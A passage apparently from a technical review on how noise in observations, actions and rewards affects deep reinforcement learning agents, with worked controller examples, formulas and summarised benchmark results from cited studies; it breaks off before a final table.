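The noise now adds only 0.025 to the clean cost of 1, compared with 3.33 for the constant gain k = 1. A policy that receives only the current reading cannot follow this rule, because its input doesn't include the number of earlier readings. Standard PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC all train policies of this kind. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found that agents with memory did far better than TD3 and SAC when readings were noisy and incomplete. Walking is harder than the example above, because old readings soon become outdated.

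The critic has the same difficulty, since it has to assign one value to a reading that several states can produce. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) calls this aliasing and illustrates it with two clearly labelled doors, one leading to a treasure and one to a tiger. Both rooms are dark, so an agent that remembers only its latest observation cannot tell them apart once inside, and its critic gives "dark" the average value of the two rooms. If the reward comes only after the agent has entered, a critic that learns from single steps will undervalue the treasure door and overvalue the tiger door. Sensor noise causes a milder form of this effect by making the critic mix up neighbouring states.

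Averaging over neighbouring states also flattens what a network learns. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, a study of robots that copy human demonstrations, sets out the statistical rule. If the true input has variance V and its measurement error has variance s², a least-squares fit keeps only this share of the true slope:

share = V / (V + s²)

With V = 1 and s = 0.5, the share is 0.8, the same factor by which the best agent in the earlier one-step example shrank its reading. The flatter slope is correct for predicting from noisy readings, but it is a drawback in a critic because the policy learns from differences in value, and the noise makes those differences smaller. The noisy next reading also makes the critic's target vary between samples.

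### Noise in training against noise in testing

Glossop and colleagues reported in 2022 that observation noise did far more harm in training than in testing. On cart-pole, with episodes of up to 250 steps, they compared PPO and SAC with two robust variants: RARL, which trains against one simulated adversary, and RAP, which trains against a group of them. The return for each step was between 0 and 1, and they averaged every result over 25 test episodes.

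All four agents performed well when they were trained without noise and tested with white noise on their observations. The differences between them were small, though PPO did best at high noise levels, and the robust variants had no clear advantage. Slowly varying errors were much more harmful than white noise. When the error followed a triangle or sawtooth wave, the returns of all four agents soon fell to near zero. This fits the two-controller example, where errors that persist from step to step do not cancel.

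The team then trained PPO and RAP for a million steps with various levels of white noise. With any noise in the observations, the average return fell to nearly zero. So a noise level that barely harmed a finished policy could prevent an agent from learning the task. One suggested explanation was that the agents failed to learn the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO for up to two million steps to check whether more training would help. The results got worse, but the noise in that check was on the physics, not the observations. The finding on observation noise therefore rests on two algorithms, one simple task and one training length, and Gu and colleagues' HalfCheetah results suggest the opposite.

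### SAC on three noisy tasks

Bordne and Biedenkapp investigated why noise disrupts learning. If errors average to zero, their effect on learning should average out too, provided the agent gives early and late data equal weight. Neural networks often don't, because they fit the first data they see and gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Such an agent could get stuck with the errors in its early samples. The team therefore predicted that methods that preserve plasticity would help more as the noise grows.

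They trained SAC for a million steps on three Control Suite tasks, walker-run, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, with independent Gaussian noise on every reading. They used five seeds per setting and replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, the number of training updates per step in the simulator. More updates on the same data should make overfitting worse. They compared four versions of SAC:

- the standard algorithm
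- SAC with resets, which give the policy and critics fresh random weights every 200,000 steps and let them learn again
- SAC with layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the networks within a stable range
- SAC with both

To measure plasticity, the team paused training and gave the network a small new task. They shifted its current predictions by random amounts, trained it briefly on these new targets and recorded how much of the error disappeared:

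plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A value near 1 means that the network can still learn quickly, and a value near 0 that it has almost stopped learning.

Mild observation noise badly hurt standard SAC's performance on quadruped-run and humanoid-walk. Resets, layer normalization and the two combined all improved final returns on both tasks, with larger gains on quadruped-run. Averaged over the tasks, the advantage of resets over standard SAC grew with the noise, as predicted. Resets alone also beat resets with layer normalization at all three noise levels.

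This advantage grows in relative terms. The team normalized scores within each noise level, so the same gap in points counts for more when noise has pushed all returns closer together. The average also hides differences between tasks. None of the methods helped on walker-run, and all four versions reached about the same return on humanoid-walk at the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.05).

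Higher replay ratios did not generally make SAC more vulnerable to noise, which counts against overfitting as the main explanation. The plasticity measurements were mixed. On quadruped-run, most agents that failed to improve on random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more agents lost it when the noise was stronger. The pattern was weaker on humanoid-walk. On walker-run, noise left the critics more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept agents from settling early on a simple way of moving. These are correlations, and Bordne and Biedenkapp note that they did not test the mechanism directly. An agent that fails for some other reason may lose its plasticity as a result.

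In the worst case, on quadruped-run with noise of 0.05 and a replay ratio of 4, the value estimates of standard SAC's critic diverged. The highest Q-values grew enormously, and training did not recover. The critic's training target includes its own predictions, so one overestimate can lead to another. Earlier research cited in the paper found that fitting very large targets is especially damaging to plasticity, so diverging values can cause the loss of plasticity as well as the failure to learn.

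Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC under noise, keeping the value estimates stable is more important than preventing overfitting to early samples. Layer normalization mainly prevented the estimates from diverging, but the agents still lost some plasticity, while resets protected against both problems. The evidence for divergence comes mostly from quadruped-run. On humanoid-walk at the same noise level, the Q-values remained stable, but the agents still did poorly. Part of that loss in performance may be unavoidable for any agent with such noisy sensors, and part may be because none of the four versions had memory.

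## Action noise: commands that are not executed exactly

Motor errors leave the agent better informed than sensor errors do. The agent cannot predict how the motors will distort a command, but the next sensor reading shows exactly where the robot ended up, so the agent can choose its next command from that reading alone.

### A new rule for the next state

In the clean simulator, P(s′ | s, ã) is the probability of reaching state s′ when the robot executes action ã in state s. With action noise, the agent gives a command a, and the motors execute some ã drawn from a distribution ρ(ã | a). Bordne and Biedenkapp write the new transition rule as an average over the executed actions:

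P′(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, ã) ρ(ã | a) dã

This rule depends only on the current state and command, so the task is still a Markov decision process, but its transitions are more random. The reward averages in the same way. The agent doesn't need to know ã, because it stores the command with the state that followed, and over many such steps the critic learns how good the command is on average. With enough data, the agent can in principle learn the best policy for P′, which needs no memory.

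This holds only if the errors are independent from step to step. If a motor stays weak for a whole episode, the next state depends on that weakness, which the current reading doesn't show. *MSK-Bench* tests both kinds of error on a simulated human body with 416 muscles. A running policy trained with DynSyn-SAC, a version of SAC adapted to muscles, succeeded in 96% of episodes without added errors. Independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 on the muscle commands lowered this to 84%. When each muscle instead kept a random strength error of up to 10% for the whole episode, the policy succeeded in only 2%. The two errors are in different units, but the persistent one was far more damaging.

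### Two controllers and one noisy motor

In the earlier example, a controller moves a point to position 0, and noisy readings made the fast controller (k = 1) worse than the slow one (k = 0.2). Now let the reading be exact and the command noisy:

x′ = x − kx + n

The variance V of the position follows V′ = (1 − k)²V + σ², which settles at:

V = σ² / (k(2 − k))

For k = 1 this is σ², the same as under observation noise. For k = 0.2 it is σ²/0.36 ≈ 2.8σ², 25 times the σ²/9 that the slow controller had with a noisy sensor. Starting from x = 1, the expected costs over 1,000 steps are:

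| Half-width of the noise | k = 1, either channel | k = 0.2, noisy reading | k = 0.2, noisy command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.87 | 5.09 |
| 0.1 | 4.33 | 3.15 | 12.01 |
| 0.2 | 14.32 | 4.26 | 39.71 |

The fast controller now does better at every noise level, as it did without noise. The controller multiplies an error in the reading by k before it affects the position, so a low gain keeps most of it out. But an error in the command affects the position in full, whatever the gain, and the controller can only correct it afterwards. With k = 1 the error is gone after one step, while with k = 0.2 a third of it remains after five.

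Robustness to one kind of noise does not necessarily carry over to another, and tuning against one kind can make an agent more vulnerable to the other. If the sensor and the motor both have independent errors of variance σ², the best constant gain k is about 0.62, which gives a variance of 1.62σ², compared with 2σ² for k = 1 and 2.89σ² for k = 0.2. By the same logic, the penalties that made PPO less sensitive to noisy readings might slow its response to motor errors.

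Trained policies can also tolerate one kind of noise and fail under the other. In *MSK-Bench*, a SAC policy stood upright in 100% of episodes with action noise of σ = 0.10, but in none with observation noise of 0.02. DynSyn-SAC's jumping policy was more sensitive to action noise, succeeding in 42% of episodes with observation noise of 0.10 but in only 8% with action noise of 0.10. The two scales are not comparable, since the observation noise applies to normalized readings. But a mismatch of scales would make the same kind of noise look worse for both policies, so it doesn't explain why they differ.

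### Inertia, torque limits and the distance from a fall

A torque error changes a joint's acceleration, and it takes time for the acceleration to change the speed and the position. Independent errors partly cancel in the meantime. For a mass m that receives a new force every Δt seconds, with errors of standard deviation σ, the velocity error after t steps is typically:

(Δt/m) · σ · √t

A constant error of size σ would instead produce a velocity error of (Δt/m) · σ · t, which after 100 steps is ten times the error from independent noise. Heavier bodies build up less velocity error. With independent noise, quadrupling the command rate at the same σ also halves the error over a given time. The same stated noise level can therefore be mild on one simulator and severe on another.

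Torque limits can increase or reduce robustness to action noise. Clipping removes part of the noise from commands near the limit, but a robot that already uses full torque has no extra torque to correct an error. A gait that relies on maximum torque may therefore be fragile even though it receives less noise.

The third influence is how close the preferred motion comes to a fall. Under the controller with k = 1, the point's position after each step equals the latest motor error. If the episode ends when the point moves more than 0.3 from zero, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has about a two in a million chance of causing a failure within 1,000 steps. The chance is 6% at σ = 0.075 and 93% at σ = 0.10. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation of 0.10 never exceeds 0.173, so it never causes a failure. When a fall ends the episode, a small increase in noise can turn a negligible loss into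 a nearly total one, and the rare large errors matter most.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define the safety margin more generally. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, and an action is viable if it leads to another viable state. The more viable actions a state offers, the less likely it is that a random error will turn a safe command into a fatal one. In their example of a walk past a cliff, policies that keep more of these options open stay further from the edge and take longer to reach the target. (They obtained such policies with an entropy bonus.)

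Success rates from *MSK-Bench*, in percent, vary widely between movements at the same noise level:

| Movement | Algorithm | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | DynSyn-SAC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Running | DynSyn-SAC | 96 | 94 | 84 | 68 |
| Jumping | DynSyn-SAC | 70 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Crossing sliding terrain | DepRL | 100 | 22 | 22 | 12 |
| Walking and turning | DepRL | 46 | 60 | 62 | 68 |

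A crawling body is already near the floor, while a jumping one has to land safely ten times to succeed. The tasks also have different success criteria (crawling only has to cover two metres), so the margin explains only part of the contrast. DepRL, another algorithm designed for muscles, lost most of its success on sliding terrain at the smallest noise level. Its success at walking and turning rose with the noise, for unclear reasons.

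### Noise that the agent adds itself

Many papers use "action noise" for the random variation that an agent adds to its commands to explore. The agent stores the resulting action, and usually stops adding noise during testing. When motor errors change the action that is executed, the agent can store only the command it sent.

A textbook example that Massiani and colleagues cite shows why it matters which action the agent records. An agent has to walk past a cliff, and the shortest path follows the edge. While learning, it sometimes takes a random step. SARSA, an on-policy method, learns the value of the agent's behaviour including the random steps, and settles on a path away from the edge. Q-learning, an off-policy method, values each action as if the agent will take the best action at every later step. It attributes the falls to the random steps, so it settles on the path along the edge.

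If the motors caused the same random steps, Q-learning would record only its commands, and in its data the command to walk along the edge would sometimes lead to a fall. This risk would be part of P′, and if it were high enough, Q-learning would also learn to keep away from the edge. Exploration noise therefore cannot replace action noise when training an off-policy agent for inexact motors.

Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploration noise in 14,400 training runs. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and a deterministic version of SAC on six tasks, with noise scales from 0.1 to 1.7, and evaluated each policy with and without the noise. On a pendulum that has to swing itself upright, a larger constant noise scale disrupted the movement, and returns tended to be lower while the noise was on (a rank correlation of −0.83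 between noise scale and return). The larger scale also helped the agent find a better policy, and returns tended to be somewhat higher once the noise was off (+0.27).

On Hopper and Walker2D, larger noise scales correlated with clearly worse policies even after the noise was turned off (−0.87 and −0.81). Strong noise tends to topple the one-legged Hopper, which ends the episode and leaves the agent with less varied experience. Reducing the noise over the course of training improved the average result on four of the six tasks. An agent can reduce its own exploration noise this way, but not the noise in its motors.

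The best level of exploration noise also seems to depend on the algorithm. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports that an on-policy method worked better with higher noise on Hopper and Walker2D and with lower noise on Ant and HalfCheetah. Hollenstein and colleagues, by contrast, recommended small noise scales on Hopper and Walker2D for the off-policy algorithms.

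### Measured losses by noise size

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, give one of the few series in which agents both trained and were scored with action noise. SafeExplorer is a version of PPO with a separate recovery controller, which takes over when the robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe. The team trained it on a version of HalfCheetah in which falls end the episode, and added Gaussian noise to every action, including those of the recovery controller. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten seeds. The return comes from the last tenth of training, and the falls are the total over all of training:

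| σ | Return | Share of noise-free return | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 100% | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 91% | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 61% | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 40% | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The drop of 397 points at σ = 0.05 could easily be chance. In two other batches, with a smaller safe region, the same noise-free configuration averaged 3,855 and 4,770, a difference of 915. The drop of 1,796 at σ = 0.10 is about four times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the result at σ = 0.20 as a collapse and note that noise of this size is comparable to the recovery controller's commands.

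The series shows that this system tolerates small motor errors on this task and that its losses grow quickly somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10. It covers only one algorithm and one task, so it does not show whether SafeExplorer is more robust than plain PPO or whether the same threshold applies to other robots. The noise may have caused the losses by disrupting learning, the finished policy's movements or the recovery controller. Testing the trained policies without noise would help separate these effects.

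Bordne and Biedenkapp offer some evidence that action noise can disrupt learning itself. They tested SAC agents with noise up to σ = 0.3, which they consider unrealistically high, and performance dropped noticeably only at the higher levels. At σ = 0.3, low plasticity tended to accompany poor returns, as it had under observation noise. Action noise leaves the state fully visible, so partial observability cannot be the only reason noisy tasks are hard to learn.

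Policies that score the same without noise can also lose different amounts under action noise. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for predictable, regular movement to SAC and tested the frozen policies with clipped Gaussian action noise. On a task where a walker has to stand, the original and modified versions scored almost the same without noise (983 and 985 out of 1,000), but the modified version did significantly better with noise. Its advantage over eight tasks combined is harder to interpret, because it already led without noise on several of them (933 against 683 on one Hopper task) and the normalized scores do not separate that lead from robustness.

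## Reward noise: learning from an inexact score

Reward noise can harm an agent only through learning, because a frozen policy doesn't use rewards. Even if the errors are independent and average to zero, the agent needs more data to find the best policy, and its networks may fit the errors along with the rewards.

### Same best policy, noisier returns

Suppose the agent receives r̃ₜ = rₜ + nₜ, where the error nₜ has mean 0 and doesn't depend on the state, the action or earlier errors. The expected discounted return of any policy is then:

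E[r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + …] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + …] + (1 + γ + γ² + …) × 0

Every policy keeps its expected return, so the order of policies doesn't change either. Individual returns do vary more. The variances of independent errors add up, and the discount factor enters squared:

added variance = σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² / (1 − γ²)

Uniform noise of half-width 0.1 has a variance of 0.01/3. At γ = 0.99, the noise adds (0.01/3)/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.168 to the variance of the discounted return, a standard deviation of about 0.41.

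Whether noise of 0.41 is large depends on the task and the stage of training. An agent that earns 5.75 per step on HalfCheetah has a discounted return of about 575, so the noise is 0.07% of the return. On a Control Suite task, an agent that earns 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, so the noise is 0.8%. An agent early in training on the same task might earn 0.01 per step, which gives a discounted return of about 1, so the noise is 41%.

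### Why learning takes longer

To improve, an agent has to find out which of two actions is better, and the difference can be tiny compared with the whole return. Suppose the values of two actions differ by δ, and the agent averages n noisy samples of each. The difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For δ to be twice that, the agent needs:

n = 8σ² / δ²

With δ = 0.01 and noise of half-width 0.1, that is about 267 samples per action if only the immediate reward is noisy, and about 13,400 if the agent compares whole discounted returns. A critic that learns from single steps is closer to the first case, because its prediction of later rewards already averages over many samples. PPO's updates use sums of many observed rewards, so they fall in between.

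The critic also has to average while its target moves. In the simplest case, it stores one number Q for each state and action and corrects it by a fraction α of the error:

Q ← Q + α(y − Q)

If the rest of the target stays fixed, this is the same equation as for the controller with a noisy sensor, with α in place of k. The variance of Q therefore settles at ασ²/(2 − α). With α = 0.1, about 5% of the noise variance remains, and the critic halves an error in 7 updates. With α = 0.01, 0.5% remains, but halving an error takes 69 updates. Meanwhile, the policy changes, and the correct values change with it. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) points out that these targets fluctuate even when rewards are exact, and reward noise adds to that fluctuation.

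Training repeatedly on the same steps from a replay buffer doesn't average out the noise in their rewards. With common SAC settings (a buffer of a million steps, batches of 256 and one update per step), the agent trains on each stored step about 256 times. The reward error is the same each time, so only other steps from similar situations can average it out. A network that fits the stored rewards too closely learns the errors as if they were part of the task.

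Reward noise also adds to the overestimation that TD3 was designed to reduce. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation s, the higher one exceeds the true value by s/√π ≈ 0.56s on average. With noise of half-width 0.1 and 25 samples per action, s is about 0.0115 and the bias is about 0.0065. If the same bias enters every target, it builds up to γ/(1 − γ) = 99 times that, or about 0.65.

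According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), TD3's less frequent policy updates give the critics time to improve before the policy can exploit their errors. Taking the lower of two critics' predictions may help less when rewards are noisy, because both critics train on the same rewards.

### Errors that don't average to zero

A constant error c in every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return if episodes never end, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But if a fall ends the episode, a positive c favors staying up and a negative c favors falling. A Walker2D robot that stands still receives 1 per step. With an average error of −1.5 it would receive −0.5, so a robot that can't yet walk would do best to fall over at once. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when normalizing rewards for one of their comparisons by dividing by the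 standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests SAC with Gaussian reward noise of mean 1 and spread 0.2. SAC did worse with the noise on HalfCheetah and Ant but better on Hopper. Because the noise has a nonzero mean, the test mostly measured the effect of shifting every reward upward. At γ = 0.99, the shift can add as much as 100 to a discounted return, while the random part has a standard deviation of only 1.4 (or 3.2 if 0.2 is the variance). On Hopper, the shift acts as an extra bonus for staying upright, which may explain the gain. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so the shift did not change which policy was best, and the drop in performance probably came from the learning process. SAC's value errors did oscillate strongly early in training.

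Errors that depend on the state can reward the wrong behaviour. If a robot's reward at each step equals its measured speed in metres per second, and the sensor reads 0.5 too high whenever the robot leans forward, then leaning earns an extra 0.5 per step. Collecting more data does not remove this error.

Errors that depend on the true reward sometimes leave the best policy unchanged. If a random number with mean 0 replaces each reward r with probability ε, the expected reward becomes (1 − ε)r. All rewards shrink by the same factor, so the order of policies stays the same. Flipped rewards are more dangerous. If a reward of +1 appears as −1 with probability e₊, and −1 appears as +1 with probability e₋, the gap between their average observed values shrinks from 2 to 2(1 − e₊ − e₋). Once e₊ + e₋ exceeds 1, the worse outcome has the higher average observed reward.

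### Correcting biased rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proposed a correction for errors of this kind. It works as follows:

1. List the possible rewards R₀, R₁, … and write down the confusion matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability that a true reward Rⱼ appears as Rₖ.
2. Find a substitute for each observed reward, such that the substitutes average to the true reward. This requires C·r̂ = R, so r̂ = C⁻¹·R.
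3. Train any standard algorithm on the substitutes.

With two possible rewards, r₊ and r₋, the substitutes are:

r̂ = ((1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) when the agent observes r₊

r̂ = ((1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) when it observes r₋

If the rewards are +1 and −1, with e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, the agent uses 1.571 in place of an observed +1 and −1.286 in place of an observed −1. When the true reward is +1, the reward the agent uses averages 0.8 × 1.571 − 0.2 × 1.286 = 1, which equals the true reward.

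The correction removes bias but increases variance. In this example, the variance when the true reward is +1 rises from 0.64 to 1.31. Wang and colleagues proved that a version of Q-learning needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as it would with exact rewards. The determinant here is 1 − e₊ − e₋ = 0.7, so the factor is about 2. If both error rates were 0.45, the factor would be 100.

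An agent that doesn't know C can estimate it. For each state-action pair, it takes the most frequent observed reward as the true one, then counts how often the other values appear. This works only if the true reward for a pair is always the same and the agent sees the pair, or something close to it, many times. Continuous rewards must first be sorted into intervals. The team used 17 for Pendulum, where rewards lie between −16.28 and 0. At a noise level of 0.3 on their scale, correcting rewards with the estimated C improved DDPG's average score from −1.23 to −1.05, a modest gain based on three runs.

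Averaging is the natural remedy for independent zero-mean noise because such noise has no bias. Averaging alone is not enough when rewards are biased. In the team's cart-pole tests, it generally failed to reach the best policy, while combining it with the correction often sped up learning.

### Averaging rewards before they reach the critic

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a network that learns to predict the reward, and used its prediction instead of the observed reward in the critic's target. In a small task where the agent can average N rewards for the same step, averaging cuts the reward's variance from σ² to σ²/N. A neural network averages over similar steps rather than identical ones.

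The team tested the idea with PPO on four tasks, training for a million steps with ten seeds. In one experiment, a uniform random number between −1 and 1 replaced the reward with probability ε. The table gives the gain in percent over the better of two baselines, plain PPO and a PPO whose value network also learned to predict rewards:

| Task | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
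| Hopper | −8 | 29 | 50 | 21 | 110 |
| Walker2D | −8 | 181 | 106 | 126 | 35 |
| Reacher | −2 | 16 | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| HalfCheetah | −13 | 111 | 213 | 556 | 2,044 |

Reward estimation helped in every noisy case. Without noise, it lowered performance by an average of 8%, presumably because the predictor makes its own errors. The size of the gains is harder to interpret because Romoff and colleagues divided each gain by the baseline's lead over a random policy. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.4, the gain was 20 times that lead, which mainly shows that the baseline had learned very little.

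Additive Gaussian noise gave smaller average gains, from 29% at σ = 0.1 to 176% at σ = 0.4. Replacing rewards is a much stronger disturbance for an agent with high rewards. If a robot receives a reward of 5 per step, replacing 40% of its rewards gives the rewards a standard deviation of about 2.5. This grows as the robot improves, while additive noise stays at 0.4. The study tested only PPO on the continuous tasks, so it doesn't show how well a reward predictor works with a replay buffer.

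### Reward noise next to other noise

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) compared reward noise with random errors in the next state, on small artificial tasks with eight states and a reward of 1 for correct sequences. During training, the discrete-action algorithms DQN, Rainbow and A3C seemed more sensitive to errors in the next state than to reward noise. Sending the agent to a wrong state in 2% of steps clearly hampered learning, but agents still made progress under Gaussian reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward itself.

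Part of this difference comes from how performance was measured. A wrong state interrupts the agent's behaviour and lowers its score immediately, even if it has learned the task. When Rajan and colleagues tested the agents without noise, errors in the next state had done much less harm, and A3C had even benefited from them, as long as the reward noise wasn't too strong. The result is also weak evidence about continuous control, where situations rarely repeat exactly.

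Lee and colleagues tested SAC in 2026 on four MuJoCo tasks with Gaussian noise in all three channels: 0.01 for observations, 1.0 for rewards and 0.1 for actions. Performance dropped under noise, but they reported no numerical returns for those conditions, so the drops can't be compared precisely across channels. The reward noise was moderate for a good agent. Without noise, SAC scored 15,241 on HalfCheetah in the same paper, or about 15 per step, so an error of 1 is about 7% of the typical reward.

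The test examined reward inflation, which multiplies rewards by a factor that grows by 2% every 100,000 steps, giving recent experience more weight. Under noise, SAC with inflation did as well as standard SAC or slightly better. The factor multiplies the reward and its error equally, so any advantage can't come from a cleaner signal.

### How reward noise can help

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the reward on purpose and reduced it steadily to zero during training. They tested SAC and PPO on nine tasks, each with frequent rewards for progress and with rare rewards for success only. Some of the average returns were:

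| Task | Rewards | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running | Frequent | 442 | 638 | 187 | 713 |
| Cheetah running | Frequent | 291 | 583 | 298 | 487 |
| Pushing a block | Frequent | 13.4 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Pushing a block | Rare | 0 | 75.6 | 0 | 40.3 |

The returns come from 100 tests of the final agents. Many of the published spreads are 0.00, so they probably don't include differences between training runs. Still, the noise improved both algorithms on a wide range of tasks.

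Ma and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. They show that one training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied without changing their expected average, and argue that more varied values lead to more varied behaviour. In a task where a car must climb a hill, standard SAC learned to apply no force, because force reduced its reward and it had not found the goal. SAC with noise covered more of the track and reached the goal.

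For example, suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5 and action B always gives 1. An agent starts with estimates of 0, tries A first and then always picks the action with the higher average so far. Without noise, it never tries B. With Gaussian reward noise of σ = 0.5, the average for A has about a 20% chance of falling below 0 at some point, and the agent then tries B. But the same noise makes small differences harder to learn. By the earlier formula, telling apart two actions whose values differ by 0.01 would take 20,000 samples of each.

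So noise can help an agent that is stuck on a poor policy but hinder one that needs accurate values to refine a good policy. Fading the noise out lets it help early in training without hindering refinement later. With SAC, Ma and colleagues stored each reward's error separately in the replay buffer so that they could shrink the errors in old steps too. This is impossible with a faulty reward sensor, because its errors are unknown and don't fade. Ma and colleagues also warn that even deliberate noise can misdirect the agent and make convergence unstable if its scale is too large.

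Exploration is a less convincing explanation when the noise is tiny. Khraishi and Okhrati found that permanent uniform reward noise of ±0.001, around a ten-thousandth of the agent's reward of about 10 per step, raised SAC's average return on HalfCheetah from 9,515 to 11,772 over five seeds. The standard deviation between seeds also fell from 1,707 to 260, so the baseline may have happened to include a poor run. Of the kinds of noise tested, reward noise performed best in four of five tasks for PPO, two for SAC and none for TD3. Each of these results, like the PPO gain on HalfCheetah, was the best of many settings.

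## How noise changes the ranking of algorithms

Noise can change the ranking of algorithms differently depending on the channel, because each channel exposes different weaknesses. In the two-controller example, the slow controller moved ahead when readings were noisy, but the fast one stayed ahead when commands were noisy. The most direct test on real algorithms would add small uniform noise to observations, actions and rewards, then compare the full ranking before and after. Most of the available evidence instead comes from studies that disturb one or two channels, usually with Gaussian noise.

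### Trained clean, tested noisy

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained PPO, DDPG and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, the on-policy predecessor of PPO) for four million steps without noise, then froze the policies and added Gaussian noise to their observations or actions. They trained each algorithm with 12 seeds per task and tested each policy for 20 episodes.

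The score sums the average return R at several noise levels, multiplied by the step Δσ between levels:

AUC = Δσ × (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …)

This is the area under the curve of return against noise. It is larger when the clean return is high and when return falls slowly as noise increases. In the table, τ measures how closely the ranking of algorithms under observation noise matches their ranking under action noise. In the two pendulum tasks, the agent balances either one or two poles on a moving cart.

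| Task | PPO, obs. | TRPO, obs. | DDPG, obs. | PPO, action | TRPO, action | DDPG, action | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 966 | 895 | 544 | 846 | 1,296 | 1,115 | −1/3 |
| Hopper | 593 | 644 | 353 | 609 | 683 | 582 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,030 | 1,046 | 1,153 | 773 | 906 | 944 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 130 | 183 | 95 | 363 | 201 | 245 | −1/3 |
| Double pendulum | 923 | 715 | 525 | 2,111 | 1,281 | 962 | 1 |

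No algorithm comes first in every case, and on two of the five tasks the ranking depends on which channel is noisy. On Walker2D, PPO comes first under observation noise and last under action noise. If the published spreads are standard deviations across seeds, PPO's 71-point lead over TRPO under observation noise is smaller than its standard error of about 111, while TRPO's 450-point lead over PPO under action noise is about four standard errors. So TRPO probably copes better with action noise on this task, but it is unclear which of the two does better under observation noise. On the pendulum task, PPO has a solid lead over TRPO under action noise, while TRPO's lead under observation noise is uncertain.

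Zhao and colleagues tabulate clean test returns only for PPO on Walker2D, which they trained both without noise and with noise of σ = 0.2 in the channel under test:

| Test noise | Trained clean | Retention | Trained noisy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, 0 | 3,724 | – | 3,683 | – |
| Observation, 0.2 | 2,522 | 68% | 3,036 | 82% |
| Observation, 0.4 | 938 | 25% | 1,304 | 35% |
| Action, 0 | 3,679 | – | 3,597 | – |
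| Action, 0.2 | 2,096 | 57% | 3,044 | 85% |
| Action, 0.4 | 920 | 25% | 1,952 | 54% |

The agents score almost the same in clean tests but perform differently under noise. This is a common way for clean scores to mislead, even when no ranking reverses. Returns during training are even more misleading. Agents trained with noisy observations averaged only 1,424 during training, against 3,129 for agents trained without noise, so anyone choosing by training return would have rejected the agents trained with noise.

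The effect of training with noisy observations depended on the task. It raised PPO's AUC under observation noise from 1,030 to 1,787 on HalfCheetah, but lowered it from 130 to 54 on the pendulum and from 923 to 161 on the double pendulum. Because these results came from the same algorithm and code, differences between tasks may explain why Gu and colleagues found a benefit on HalfCheetah while Glossop and colleagues found that noisy training ruined learning on cart-pole.

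Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO and concluded that choosing by training return often selects the least robust one. The correlation between training return and AUC was negative in 18 of 20 cases, covering five tasks and four kinds of disturbance. But with only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only three did: observation noise on Walker2D (−0.76), and observation noise (−0.95) and action noise (−0.84) on HalfCheetah. Training return also differs from the clean score. The clean-trained PPO agents earned about 600 points less in training than in clean tests, presumably because they were still exploring. A variant that explores more would look worse in training without being a worse policy.

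Model-based algorithms learn a model of the physics. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Khraishi and Okhrati cite, compared several of them in similar tests, with noise added to observations and actions.

### The order can depend on the measure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* reports a "dramatic shift in performance rankings" under uncertainty. The task is to position two masses joined by a spring. The disturbed test combines an external push with white noise on the measurements (σ = 0.20 in the matching test on a chemical reactor). LQI is a classical controller that engineers derive from an exact model of the system. Lower figures are better:

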